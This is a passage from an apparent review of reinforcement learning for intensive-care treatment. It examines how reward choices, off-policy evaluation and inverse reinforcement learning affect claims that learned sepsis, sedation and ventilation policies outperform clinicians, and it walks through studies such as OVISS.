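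The pain-only and joint policies were otherwise trained the same way, including a penalty for departing from the doctors' doses. On average, both stayed close to those doses, but they differed for patients with many other illnesses. The more of these illnesses a patient had, the more opioid and the less propofol the pain-only policy recommended relative to the doctors' doses. The joint policy recommended less opioid and more propofol for these patients. Neither policy had access to diagnoses, so both must have responded to signs of the other illnesses in the hourly measurements.

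Romero-Hernández and Camara then measured how closely the doctors' doses matched each policy for every patient in the test set. Patients whose doses were closer to the pain-only policy died more often (a rank correlation of 0.119), and those whose doses were closer to the joint policy died less often (−0.316). If we assume that 15% of the patients died and compare a random survivor with a random patient who died, the survivor's treatment would be closer to the joint policy about 76% of the time. The treatment of the patient who died would be closer to the pain-only policy about 60% of the time.

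The relation seems too strong for sedation doses alone to explain. Patients with many illnesses received doses closer to those of the pain-only policy than to those of the joint policy, and such patients die more often whatever sedatives they get. The correlations don't adjust for this. Doctors also give opioids to dying patients for comfort, which would link opioids to death even if the drugs did no harm.

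The results for pain raise the same doubt. A policy trained only to reduce pain should do at least as well on pain as one with a second goal, yet agreement with the joint policy was more strongly linked to low pain. Perhaps agreement partly identifies patients who were doing well anyway. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and observational. They have good evidence that the reward changed the doses, but much weaker evidence that the different doses would save lives.

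### A blood pressure target on top of survival

*Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning* (Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri, 2023) made a similar comparison for sepsis. It used 20,496 stays from the older Boston database and copied the AI Clinician's design, including its reward for 90-day survival. A second version of the reward also subtracts one point for every mm Hg that MAP is below 65. One four-hour step at a MAP of 55 therefore incurs a ten-point penalty, the same as a rise of five percentage points in the risk of death. This reward would have penalised doctors in the 65 Trial, who deliberately accepted a MAP of 60 to 65 in older patients.

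Adding the MAP target to the reward changed the recommended treatment substantially when MAP was low. The mortality policy withheld fluid in 5.5% of these cases, and the policy with the MAP target withheld it in 27.8%. Vasopressor doses above 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute rose from 21% of recommendations to 37%, while moderate doses fell from 39% to 14%. This shift toward high doses is to be expected, because vasopressors raise MAP and the added term rewards meeting the MAP target. Doctors gave no vasopressor 67% of the time.

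Drudi and colleagues conclude that the MAP target leads to a better policy. The lower confidence bound on that policy's estimated value was 88.64, compared with 86.01 for the mortality policy, although each policy was scored on its own reward. They point out that their policy scored higher despite a harsher reward. This is a fair argument because the MAP term can only subtract points, so the same policy would score at least 88.64 on mortality alone.

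Drudi and colleagues used policy iteration, which finds the exact best policy for a set of transition probabilities counted from the records. Within that model, no policy can beat the mortality policy on mortality, and an exact solution doesn't need the more timely feedback that they credit for the other policy's better result. If the policy with the MAP term in its reward does better on held-out patients, that term may have steered it away from doses that looked good only by luck. Or the evaluation may be too noisy to separate the two policies, since the gap of 2.6 points corresponds to little more than one death per hundred patients.

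### Why policies win on their own rewards

Suppose a survival policy would save 80 of every 100 patients and keep MAP in range 60% of the time, while a blood pressure policy would save 78 and keep it in range 85% of the time. Each beats the other on the reward it was trained for, so two research teams could report opposite winners without either making an error. If $V_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and $\pi_r$ is the best policy for that reward, then by definition

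$$V_r(\pi_r)\ge V_r(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

The best policy for a given reward scores at least as high on that reward as any other policy, even if the reward is a foolish one that increases with the norepinephrine dose. Outscoring other policies on the reward it was trained on is therefore no evidence that a policy's reward was a good choice. Learned policies only approximate the best one, so they don't always score highest on their own reward, but training on it gives them an advantage.

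Scoring each policy on its own reward and then comparing the scores is even worse, because the rewards have different units. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan and colleagues call such comparisons ill-posed and use patients' outcomes instead. Yu and Huang's mortality estimates are still circular, because each is based on a policy's score on its own reward.

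The outcome used to compare two policies can also favour one of them. The sedation study compared its policies by deaths, which only the joint policy's reward included, so the joint policy had an advantage. For a neutral comparison, researchers need an outcome that neither reward includes, such as whether patients can live independently six months later.

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, found a way to reduce the circularity. They studied ventilator settings in 1,118 Dutch intensive care admissions for COVID-19. Their policies choose the oxygen concentration and the pressure the ventilator maintains in the lungs between breaths. The reward has an intermediate part for better oxygenation and less wasted ventilation, and a final part for survival, a shorter stay and a good discharge destination. The right weight for the intermediate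 part is unknown, so the researchers tried six, from 0.25 to 8.

The researchers trained 69,120 models and derived two policies from each, one of which could change a setting by only one level at a time. Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 scored well on the weighting they were trained for. The researchers then scored these on the other five weightings, a procedure they call cross off-policy evaluation, and 44% failed. That left 9,635, or 7% of the original policies.

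This result gives some idea of how often a good score depends on one particular weighting. But all six weightings use the same reward components. In the ARDS Network trial, large breaths improved early oxygenation but increased deaths, so a reward for oxygenation could mislead at several weights. Roggeveen and colleagues say that their method requires each part of the reward to be desirable in itself. The six scores also come from the same test patients, so a policy could pass all six tests because a few of those patients happened to do well. One model whose policies passed every round still had an unexplained bias against one common combination of pressure and oxygen.

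### Scores that random doses can win

In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested whether these scores can rank policies at all. They trained four reinforcement learning algorithms on Boston sepsis records with each of three rewards. The first gave +100 if the patient survived the hospital stay and −100 if they died, the second used Raghu's formula for SOFA and lactate, and the third penalised a high NEWS2 score at every step and death at the end. They also trained a network to imitate doctors and added simple rules that ignore the patient's condition. They ran 17,550 evaluations across the three rewards, ten policies, five random seeds, nine metrics and 13 patient groups.

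The table gives the scores from weighted importance sampling for all test patients. Higher is better, and only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Policy | Mortality reward | SOFA-lactate reward | NEWS2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (actual return) | 61.54 | 9.47 | −4.39 |
| Never give either drug | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
| Always give the maximum of both | −89.05 | −12.25 | −4.62 |
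| Random doses | 86.80 | 16.26 | −3.84 |
| Doses drawn at their overall frequency | 86.87 | 16.43 | −3.78 |
| Imitation of doctors | 86.66 | 15.49 | −4.22 |
| Deep Q-network | 87.62 | 12.41 | −3.79 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 89.37 | 13.84 | −4.10 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 84.29 | 10.24 | −5.83 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |

Conservative Q-learning, which lowers the Q-values of treatments that are rare in the records, scores highest under the mortality reward. Under the SOFA-lactate reward, random doses beat all four learning algorithms. Under NEWS2, the highest score goes to a rule that ignores the patient and picks each dose as often as doctors do overall. The learned policies lost to these simple rules under two of the three rewards, even though each was scored on the reward it was trained on.

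Random dosing also matched the clinicians in Choudhary and colleagues' simulator, which leaves out rare treatments. Luo's random policy can choose any of the 25 combinations for any patient, so its high score is much harder to justify. Luo and colleagues treat a high score for random dosing as a sign that the evaluation has failed. Simple rules still outscored clinicians under all three rewards after they recalibrated the estimate of the clinicians' policy that the method relies on.

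The score for giving no drugs, 84.29, equals the return of a survivor whose record fills all 18 four-hour steps (100 × 0.99¹⁷, with a discount factor of 0.99). It must therefore rest almost entirely on one or a few such survivors, with practically no weight on anyone who died. Implicit and batch-constrained Q-learning have the same score to two decimals. A score of 86.87 matches the return of a single survivor with 15 steps.

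The choice of estimator matters more than the reward. Luo and colleagues also computed a doubly robust estimate, which combines the same weights with a model of Q-values. Under the mortality reward, conservative Q-learning scores −0.51 on this estimate instead of 89.37. Ignoring discounting, a score of −0.51 means that about half the patients die, while 89.37 means that about one in twenty do. Giving everyone the maximum dose of both drugs has the worst score in the table but ranks second of the ten policies on the doubly robust estimate. Luo and colleagues found that the model of Q-values predicts the final reward for survival or death poorly, and they consider neither estimator reliable here.

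Among unstable patients whose NEWS2 score was falling quickly, conservative Q-learning beat imitation on nearly every metric, and Luo and colleagues consider this promising. But with a dozen subgroups and nine metrics, some wins are bound to happen by chance, and importance sampling is even less reliable in smaller groups.

### The reward compared with random seeds and other choices

Researchers can compare the recommended doses directly, which avoids both circular scoring and unreliable estimators. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) did this with 7,956 sepsis patients from Boston. Their standard version used hourly steps and rewarded a fall in the predicted log-odds of death, as Peng's team had done. They then changed one design choice at a time, including the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights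 and has no medical meaning.

| Version | No vasopressor | Top fluid dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 84% | 10% |
| Standard version | 40% | 13% |
| Standard version, range over five seeds | 27–48% | 6–14% |
| Long-term reward | – | 40% |
| Four-hour steps | 29% | 32% |
| Different network to summarise the chart | 23% | 8% |
| Earlier treatment left out of the state | 0% | 38% |

Using the long-term reward, which depends on survival over a year and the last SOFA score, tripled the share of steps with the top fluid dose recommended. That share was far outside the range produced by changing only the random seed. But switching to four-hour steps or leaving out earlier treatment had nearly as large an effect. For vasopressors, changing only the seed moved the share of steps without the drug by 21 percentage points, and the result for four-hour steps falls within that range.

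The policies from different seeds recommended different doses but had similar estimated values, so those values can't be used to choose between them. Lu and colleagues saw even more variation between seeds with long-term rewards, so some of the jump to 40% may be due to the run they happened to select.

The long-term reward has a problem of its own. As printed, it is

$$U=\begin{cases}\log\left(1+\dfrac{24-Y}{C}\right) & \text{if the patient survives a year}\\[2ex] \log\left(1+\dfrac{D}{365}\right) & \text{if the patient dies after } D \text{ days}\end{cases}$$

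where $Y$ is the last SOFA score of the stay and $C$ sets how much that score matters. The figure of 40% is for $C=100$. With that value, a patient who survives the year after a perfect final SOFA score of 0 earns log 1.24, the same as a patient who dies on day 88. Anyone who dies later in the year earns more than the survivor. This may be a misprint, because Lu and colleagues say that with a large $C$ only survival time matters. If their code follows the printed formula, part of the change in fluid comes from a reward that prefers some deaths to recovery. They did find more frequent high fluid doses at every value of $C$ they tried, however.

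They do have a convincing explanation for the effect of treatment history. Fluid can build up in the lungs, and vasopressors can damage the heart and circulation over time. If the state doesn't record how much a patient has already received, the algorithm can't learn that the next dose is riskier than the last, so heavy treatment looks better than it is. Without that history, the policy recommended a vasopressor at every step. Three earlier sepsis studies, including those by Raghu's and Peng's teams, had left treatment history out.

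Luo and colleagues' experiments allow another comparison with random seeds. They used an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match, to measure how well each policy's dose levels matched the doctors'. A policy that never gives either drug scores 0.20.

| Algorithm | Mortality reward | SOFA-lactate reward | NEWS2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
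| Implicit Q-learning | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

These scores vary by no more than about 0.02 between seeds. Switching from the mortality reward to NEWS2 changes the match by several times that much for the first two algorithms, raising it for one and lowering it for the other. The reward has little effect on the other two. Implicit Q-learning's typical distance from the doctors' fluid doses, for example, is 578.13 mL under both the mortality and SOFA-lactate rewards. How much the reward matters thus depends on how freely an algorithm can depart from the treatments in the records, since one that mostly imitates doctors will recommend similar doses whatever its reward.

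Lu and colleagues suggest looking for recommendations that stay the same when the design changes, and having clinicians check those. That would remove much of the noise from seeds and arbitrary weights, but not a bias that every version shares. Two of their versions, with different networks, both recommended vasopressors for patients with SOFA scores below 5 five to seven times as often as doctors gave them. Lu and colleagues think the algorithms may not have accounted for how sick patients were, so the match between versions is no reason to give mildly ill patients vasopressors more often.

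## Under which rewards can a policy outperform clinicians at all?

Before anyone can check whether a policy outperforms clinicians, its developers have to say which reward they mean, which patients, and which clinicians. Write $V_r^P(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, averaged over a population of patients $P$. The policy outperforms clinicians if

$$V_r^P(\pi) > V_r^P(\pi_c)$$

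where $\pi_c$ is the clinicians' policy. Changing $r$ can reverse the result, as an invented intensive care unit shows. Each patient stays for five four-hour steps. The mortality reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, the surrogate reward is one point for each step with MAP in range, and the inferred reward is the same minus 0.3 points for each litre of fluid.

| Policy | Survival | Steps in range | Fluid (litres) | Mortality reward | Surrogate reward | Inferred reward |
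|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 70% | 3.5 | 3 | 40 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| High-dose policy | 68% | 4.5 | 7 | 36 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Low-dose policy | 73% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 46 | 3.0 | 2.25 |

The low-dose policy outperforms clinicians on mortality, the high-dose policy outperforms them on the surrogate, and neither does so on the inferred reward.

Whether a policy outperforms clinicians also depends on the patient population. Suppose a policy raises survival from 80% to 84% in patients under 65 but lowers it from 60% to 57% in older ones. It would save one more patient in every 200 at a hospital where half the patients are older, but lose about one more in every 110 at a hospital where 70% are.

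### Mortality and surrogates

Under a mortality reward, the claim that a policy outperforms clinicians is well defined and matters to patients. A policy can in principle do better, since doctors may not already save everyone who can be saved, but this is hard to show. Detecting the low-dose policy's three-point advantage would take a trial with thousands of patients in each arm, and records are a poor substitute. Gottesman and colleagues found that a cohort of 3,855 patients gave an effective sample size of only a few dozen for judging one sepsis policy. They conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice. However, the policies that researchers can evaluate best this way differ least from what doctors already do, so they have the least room to save more patients.

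A claim that a policy improves a surrogate outcome is much easier to check. If researchers checked each patient's mean arterial pressure once, a trial would need only about 60 patients per arm to detect the difference between 70% and 90% of patients in range. But the trial would show only that the policy controls blood pressure, and in several trials the group with better surrogate values had more deaths.

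### Why no policy beats clinicians who are optimal by assumption

Inferred rewards raise a different problem. In its original form, inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the doctors' action always has the highest Q-value:

$$Q_c(s,a_c)\ge Q_c(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Here $a_c$ is the action doctors take in state $s$, and $Q_c$ is the return to expect if they carry on as usual afterwards.

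Now take any other policy and find the last step at which it departs from the doctors' choices. From then on it follows them, so the departure is worth $Q_c(s,a)$, and replacing it with the doctors' action can't lower the return. The departure before it is now the last one, so the same argument applies again. Once every departure is gone, only the clinicians' policy is left, and its return is at least as high as that of the policy we started with:

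$$V_r(\pi_c)\ge V_r(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy } \pi$$

Under a reward fitted to make the clinicians' decisions optimal, a new policy can match the clinicians but never outperform them. Many rewards usually fit the same records, but this limit applies to all of them. More data or a better algorithm wouldn't remove it. If a study reports that a policy outperformed the clinicians under such a reward, then either the reward doesn't make their decisions optimal, the new patients respond differently from the recorded ones, or the estimate is wrong.

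Riachi and colleagues warn that treating medical records as optimal demonstrations undermines the goal of improving on current practice. They consider learning only from patients who did well, but point out that this would leave mostly milder cases in the data.

One option is to assume that doctors fall short of optimal by a limited amount. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies this assumption to several groups of demonstrators at once. Researchers declare how far each group may be from optimal, and the method keeps every reward consistent with all the declarations. If they declare that hospital A loses at most 2 points of return and hospital B at most 5, the method discards any reward under which some policy would beat A by more than 2 points or B by more than 5. Adding a third hospital can shrink the set of remaining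 rewards but cannot enlarge it.

This makes improvement possible, but the researchers set its upper limit themselves. If they declare a maximum shortfall of $\varepsilon$, then under every remaining reward

$$V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_c)\le\varepsilon$$

Kim and colleagues' guarantees also require that the declarations don't exclude the true reward. If hospital A loses 6 points, a declaration of 2 excludes it. They tested the method on a grid world and on language models, where experimenters can know how good the demonstrators are. It is hard to see how anyone could know this for a hospital without first knowing the best treatment.

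### When clinicians choose noisily

Under the Boltzmann model, with a rationality parameter $\beta$ of 1, doctors choose a treatment worth one point more than the alternative 73% of the time. If the inferred rewards are 1 and 0, doctors average 0.73 points. A policy that always picks the better treatment averages 1 point, an apparent gain of 0.27.

The assumption of noise produces this gain just as the assumption of optimality produced the impossibility. For any share $p$ of doctors who choose the more common of two treatments, the model with $\beta=1$ implies that always choosing it gains

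$$(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This gain is positive for every split except an even one or complete agreement. So wherever doctors disagree unevenly, the model implies that a policy could outperform them, without using any outcome data. The number of points gained is also arbitrary, since rewards of 10 and 0 with $\beta=0.1$ give the same 73% but a gain of 2.7.

Now suppose that the doctors never made a mistake. The remaining 27% of patients needed the less common treatment, for reasons that the doctors could see but the database doesn't contain. Each correct treatment earns 1 point, so the doctors average 1 point per patient and the policy that always makes the common choice averages 0.73.

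| Why 27% got the other treatment | Clinicians' score | Score of always making the common choice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors slipped | 0.73 | 1 | +0.27 |
| The patients needed it | 1 | 0.73 | −0.27 |

The records are identical in both rows, so no statistical method can distinguish the two cases using only recorded states and treatments. Benac and colleagues say the choice between such explanations depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors.

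In practice, some departures will be slips and others will have good reasons. If correcting a slip does as much good as ignoring a good reason does harm, the new policy helps as long as fewer than half of the departures had a good reason. But ignoring a good reason may do more harm, for instance if it means giving a litre of fluid to someone whose heart can't handle it. If the harm is five times as large as the good, the policy helps only if fewer than one in six departures had a good reason.

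Benac and colleagues' experiment with a simulator of brain tumour treatment shows that good decisions can look like mistakes when an algorithm lacks information the doctor had. They generated one set of near-optimal chemotherapy decisions and then hid different measurements from the algorithm. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to match 6% of the decisions when one measurement was hidden, and 12% of the same decisions when everything except the time was hidden.

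Researchers need information from outside these records to tell slips from good reasons. They could randomise patients to the two treatments or ask doctors why they departed from the usual one. *Learning from Disagreement* proposes collecting such information while a system is in use. It contrasts studies that treat a doctor's departure from the learned policy as evidence of error with its own approach, in which the system learns from doctors who override it. Under this approach, success would mean fewer overrides because the recommendations had improved. This would still be agreement with doctors, which benefits patients only if the doctors' objections were right.

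### Treating departures from consensus as mistakes

In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) relied on the consensus among clinicians. They used Boston records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, and sorted each group's measurements into 200 states. They inferred a reward from all the treatment courses, calculated how much expected reward each course lost relative to the best action in each state, and discarded the half of the courses that lost the most. Then they inferred a second reward from the remaining courses. They reasoned that a course with a few recognisable mistakes probably contains others that are harder to spot.

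The new policy consistently earned more reward for patients with low blood pressure. In sepsis the gains were uneven, with Black patients gaining significantly more than White patients. This could mean that Black patients had received worse treatment, or that the 200 states leave out more of what Black patients' doctors were responding to. Bovenzi and colleagues measured the gains in inferred reward, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

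There is some reason to doubt the sepsis reward itself. After pruning, patients in the 25 highest-rated states were breathing 100% oxygen on average, compared with 21% in ordinary air. Doctors give pure oxygen to seriously ill patients, so a policy that steered patients towards those states would be unlikely to improve their care. The low blood pressure reward looks more sensible because average lactate was 2.0 in the highest-rated states and 5.3 in the lowest-rated ones.

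### Averaging out errors

Algorithms sometimes outperform the people they learned from, and removing random error is one way they can do this. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality-test profiles whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. On average, the psychologists' judgements had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.31 for the formulas.

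The formulas outperformed the psychologists because the psychologists were inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may judge the same profile differently, while a formula always gives the same answer. According to Goldberg's equation, inconsistency reduced the value of the average psychologist's rule from 0.31 to about 0.24, and insights that a linear formula can't express added back only about 0.05.

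*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 such studies and found that models of judges did better than the judges on average. The advantage was usually small, and sometimes the judges did better. When 123 physicians assessed the circulation of intensive care patients, the model's correlation with the measured state was 0.05 higher than theirs. When pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsies, the model predicted survival slightly less well than they did. These tasks are also easier to score than treatment decisions, because a diagnosis is right or wrong whatever the judge says, whereas nobody observes how a patient would have done on another dose.

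*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a program that picks each action exactly as often as a group of experts does can never outperform the best of them, because its average reward is the average of theirs, but a program that always picks their most common action sometimes can. If three doctors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. In the paper's experiments, chess programs trained on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached about 1500 when they nearly always played the likeliest move. A program trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its training games.

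The method works only if experts make different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on statements by 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only about 20% of the facts right. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the errors were random and the truth was the most common answer. Abreu and colleagues note that real people often share misconceptions, but they describe a second way that can work even then, in which experts appear more often in the data on the subjects they know. In a hospital, this might happen if heart specialists treated most of the patients whose shock came from heart failure.

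An algorithm that copies the majority makes a common mistake more common. Suppose that in the years before NICE-SUGAR, 60% of doctors kept glucose in the normal range. A policy that followed the most common choice would have done so for every patient. At the trial's estimate of 2.6 extra deaths per hundred patients treated this way, the policy would have caused about one more death per hundred patients overall than the doctors did.

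### Extrapolating from ranked examples

An algorithm can use ranked demonstrations to infer what makes one better than another, and then outperform the best of them. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) tested this on eight Atari video games, using twelve ranked plays of each game by partly trained programs. A neural network learned a reward that gave higher-ranked plays a higher total, and a second program then practised to maximise that reward. That program beat the best of the twelve plays in seven of the eight games. In Breakout, it averaged 221 points, while the best demonstration scored 32.

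The method assumes that a reward that ranks the demonstrations correctly will also be right about behaviour that none of them contains. Any policy that outperforms the demonstrators relies on this assumption, because it has to do things they did not. The assumption can fail. In Hero, the new program scored zero, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235. In Pong, the learned reward came to favour long, close games. The researchers noticed these failures because they could check the program's results against the games' own scores. Their program had also practised for 50 million frames, and no hospital could allow the equivalent practice on patients.

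Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove a condition under which a learned reward is good enough. If $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy and $\pi_c$ stands for the demonstrators, the new policy is certain to outperform them when

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_c) > \varepsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

The values on the left use the true reward, $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error in the learned reward in any state, and $\varepsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the best policy's. The guarantee applies only if the demonstrators are bad enough and the learned reward is accurate enough.

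For clinicians, this standard is demanding. Suppose the true reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the best policy would save five more patients in every hundred, so the left side is about 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error must be below 0.00025 in every state, even if $\varepsilon_\Phi$ is zero. Limiting stays to twenty steps relaxes this to about 0.0014. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a less accurate reward might also work, but without a guarantee.

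Brown, Goo and Niekum avoid needing a person to rank the examples by training a program to imitate the demonstrator, adding more and more random actions, and assuming that performance falls as the randomness increases. This assumption is safe in most video games. But in Choudhary and colleagues' sepsis simulator, random dosing saved as many patients as the estimated clinicians' policy, so a ranking by randomness would have contained no information about survival.

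The closest clinical equivalent is *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, which ranks patients' courses, though patients, unlike Atari players, don't all start from the same position. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) learns from successes and failures instead of a full ranking, and gives most weight to the states where behaviour differed most between the two. This weighting could be misleading in intensive care, because doctors also behave differently when a patient is getting worse.

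Better demonstrators don't necessarily solve the problem. Kim and colleagues construct examples in which a mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour comes arbitrarily close to the best policy, but a reward fitted to the demonstrators' ranking stays wrong by a fixed amount. The same can happen with a reward fitted by the Boltzmann approach.

### Guarantees over a whole class of rewards

A policy might also outperform clinicians under every reward that someone could reasonably hold. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as survival and time off the ventilator. The weights $w$ are unknown, but none is negative and they add up to 1. The algorithm looks for the policy with the best worst case:

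$$v^*=\max_{\pi}\min_{w}\; w\cdot\left(\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_c)\right)$$

where $\mu(\pi)$ lists how much of each feature the policy achieves. The earlier method of Abbeel and Ng tries to match the expert on every feature, so the learner does almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly", as Syed and Schapire put it.

Suppose clinicians achieve 70% survival and keep patients off the ventilator 60% of the time. Policy X achieves 72% and 65%, and policy Y achieves 76% and 55%. X beats the clinicians by at least 2 points however the reward weights the two outcomes, while Y would lose by 5 if the reward counted only ventilation. Syed and Schapire also allow mixtures, which pick a policy at random for each patient. Using Y for about one patient in five and X for the rest raises the guaranteed gain to nearly 3 points.

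The guaranteed gain $v^*$ is never negative, because a policy that copies the clinicians has a gain of zero. As the impossibility result implies, $v^*$ is positive only if no set of weights makes the clinicians optimal, since no policy can beat them under a reward for which their choices are already the best possible.

The guarantee depends on choosing the right features and the right sign for each. If researchers list a higher MAP as good, the chosen policy must not lower it, although the older patients in OPTPRESS did better with the lower target. If they leave out delirium, the policy can cause more of it without being penalized. The calculation also requires estimates of what each policy would achieve, which in a hospital have to come from records. Still, for a short list of outcomes that everybody agrees on, this seems the most defensible way to outperform clinicians without first agreeing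 on a single reward.

### The average clinician, the best clinician or a guideline

Whether a model outperforms clinicians depends on the comparator. In Goldberg's results, the average formula scored 0.31, above the average psychologist (0.28) but below the averaged judgements of all 29 psychologists (0.35) and the best psychologist (0.39).

Sepsis studies nearly always compare a policy with the average pattern of treatment in the records. Suppose five doctors treat similar patients and have survival rates of 66%, 68%, 70%, 72% and 74%. A policy that achieves 71% beats their average of 70%, but two of the five do better than the policy. The hospital might gain more by finding out what those two do differently than by adopting the policy.

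Even if all five doctors treat equally sick patients, chance makes it hard to identify the best one. With 200 patients each, chance alone shifts a doctor's observed survival rate by about 3 points either way. If all five had a true rate of 70%, the highest observed rate would be about 74% on average. A fair comparison would pick the best doctor on one set of patients and measure that doctor's results on another. The records would also have to show who made each decision, which is difficult in a unit where several doctors share a patient.

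A guideline is a more stable comparator because it doesn't vary between doctors, but it can also become the standard for what counts as correct. One study in Kaufmann and Wittmann's analysis scored 40 general practitioners on how well their decisions to prescribe antidepressants matched those of a guideline expert. Nobody can outperform the guideline under that scoring, just as nobody can outperform clinicians who are assumed to be optimal. Researchers can avoid this by treating the guideline as one more policy and scoring it on survival alongside the doctors. But the sepsis guidelines give a blood pressure target and a first drug, not a dose for each four-hour period. Researchers would have to fill in the missing doses, and a learned policy could outperform the guideline only because they chose those doses badly.

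## Have policies that beat clinicians on paper been confirmed in trials?

No randomised trial appears to have assigned patients with sepsis to a policy learned from hospital records and measured their survival. The evidence that such policies beat clinicians, including the AI Clinician's high score, comes from off-policy evaluation. The closest thing to a test involves the drug vasopressin. In 2025, a reinforcement learning study found lower mortality when doctors' use of vasopressin matched a learned rule, which usually advised starting it earlier and in far more patients. In 2026, a trial with almost 4,000 patients found that earlier vasopressin didn't improve survival.

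### How weighted importance sampling works

Suppose researchers have the records of sixteen patients, each of whom went through two decisions. At each decision, doctors raised the vasopressor dose 25% of the time and held it steady 75% of the time. A new policy would raise it 80% of the time. Weighted importance sampling gives each patient a weight, which is larger the more the recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have done:

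$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_c(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_c$ is the clinicians' policy. A patient whose doctors raised the dose twice gets a weight of (0.80/0.25)², or 10.24, while one whose doctors held it steady twice gets (0.20/0.75)², or 0.07.

| Doctors raised the dose | Patients | Survivors | Weight of each patient | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
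| Twice | 1 | 1 | 10.24 | 10.24 |
| Once | 6 | 4 | 0.85 | 5.12 |
| Never | 9 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.64 |

The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' returns:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the return is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the new policy's estimated survival rate is 14.15/16, or 88%. Twelve of the sixteen patients, or 75%, survived under their doctors. The new policy therefore seems to save 13 more patients in every hundred.

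However, one patient accounts for almost two thirds of the total weight. If she had died, the new policy's estimated survival rate would have been 24%, while the survival rate under the doctors' treatment would have dropped only to 69%.

The *effective sample size* measures how badly the weights are concentrated:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size in this example is 256/109.3, or about 2.3, so the estimate is about as unreliable as one from treating two or three patients under the new policy and counting the survivors.

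The problem gets worse with every further decision, because each one multiplies the weights again. With 10,000 patients, a much more cautious policy that raises the dose 35% of the time instead of 25% has an effective sample size of about 3,900 after eighteen decisions, the usual number in sepsis studies with four-hour steps. After 120 decisions, it is about 20. Gottesman and colleagues' figure of a few dozen effective patients out of 3,855 is therefore not unusual, and they advised researchers in their 2019 guidelines to check the effective sample size before trusting a result.

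A confidence interval doesn't fully protect against this. Researchers usually compute one by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing patients from the same records and recalculating the estimate each time. If the few patients with large weights all happened to live, they will be alive in every redraw that includes them, and the interval will be too narrow.

### What the doctors knew and the chart omits

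Weighted importance sampling also assumes that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. One check in the same 2019 guidelines is whether the algorithm had access to all the variables that doctors used. When it didn't, the comparison has *hidden confounding*, which data from more patients doesn't remove.

In a hypothetical group of 200 patients with septic shock, all the charts look the same, and a learned rule advises vasopressin for everyone. For 12 of the patients, the doctors and family have agreed not to add more treatments, so they don't get vasopressin, and 9 die. Half of the other 188 get the drug. It has no effect, and 31 of the 94 patients in each half die.

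In the records, 31 of 94 patients on vasopressin died (33%), compared with 40 of 106 without it (38%), an odds ratio of 0.81. Importance sampling would estimate that giving everyone the drug lowers mortality from 35.5% to 33%, although the drug has no effect. The effective sample size is 94, so checking it would not reveal the error.

### The OVISS rule for vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent recent study to report that a learned policy outperformed clinicians. Its main result is also an odds ratio of 0.81. The study, called OVISS, examined when doctors should add vasopressin for patients already on norepinephrine. Guidelines suggest adding it if norepinephrine alone doesn't raise blood pressure enough, but there has been little evidence on timing.

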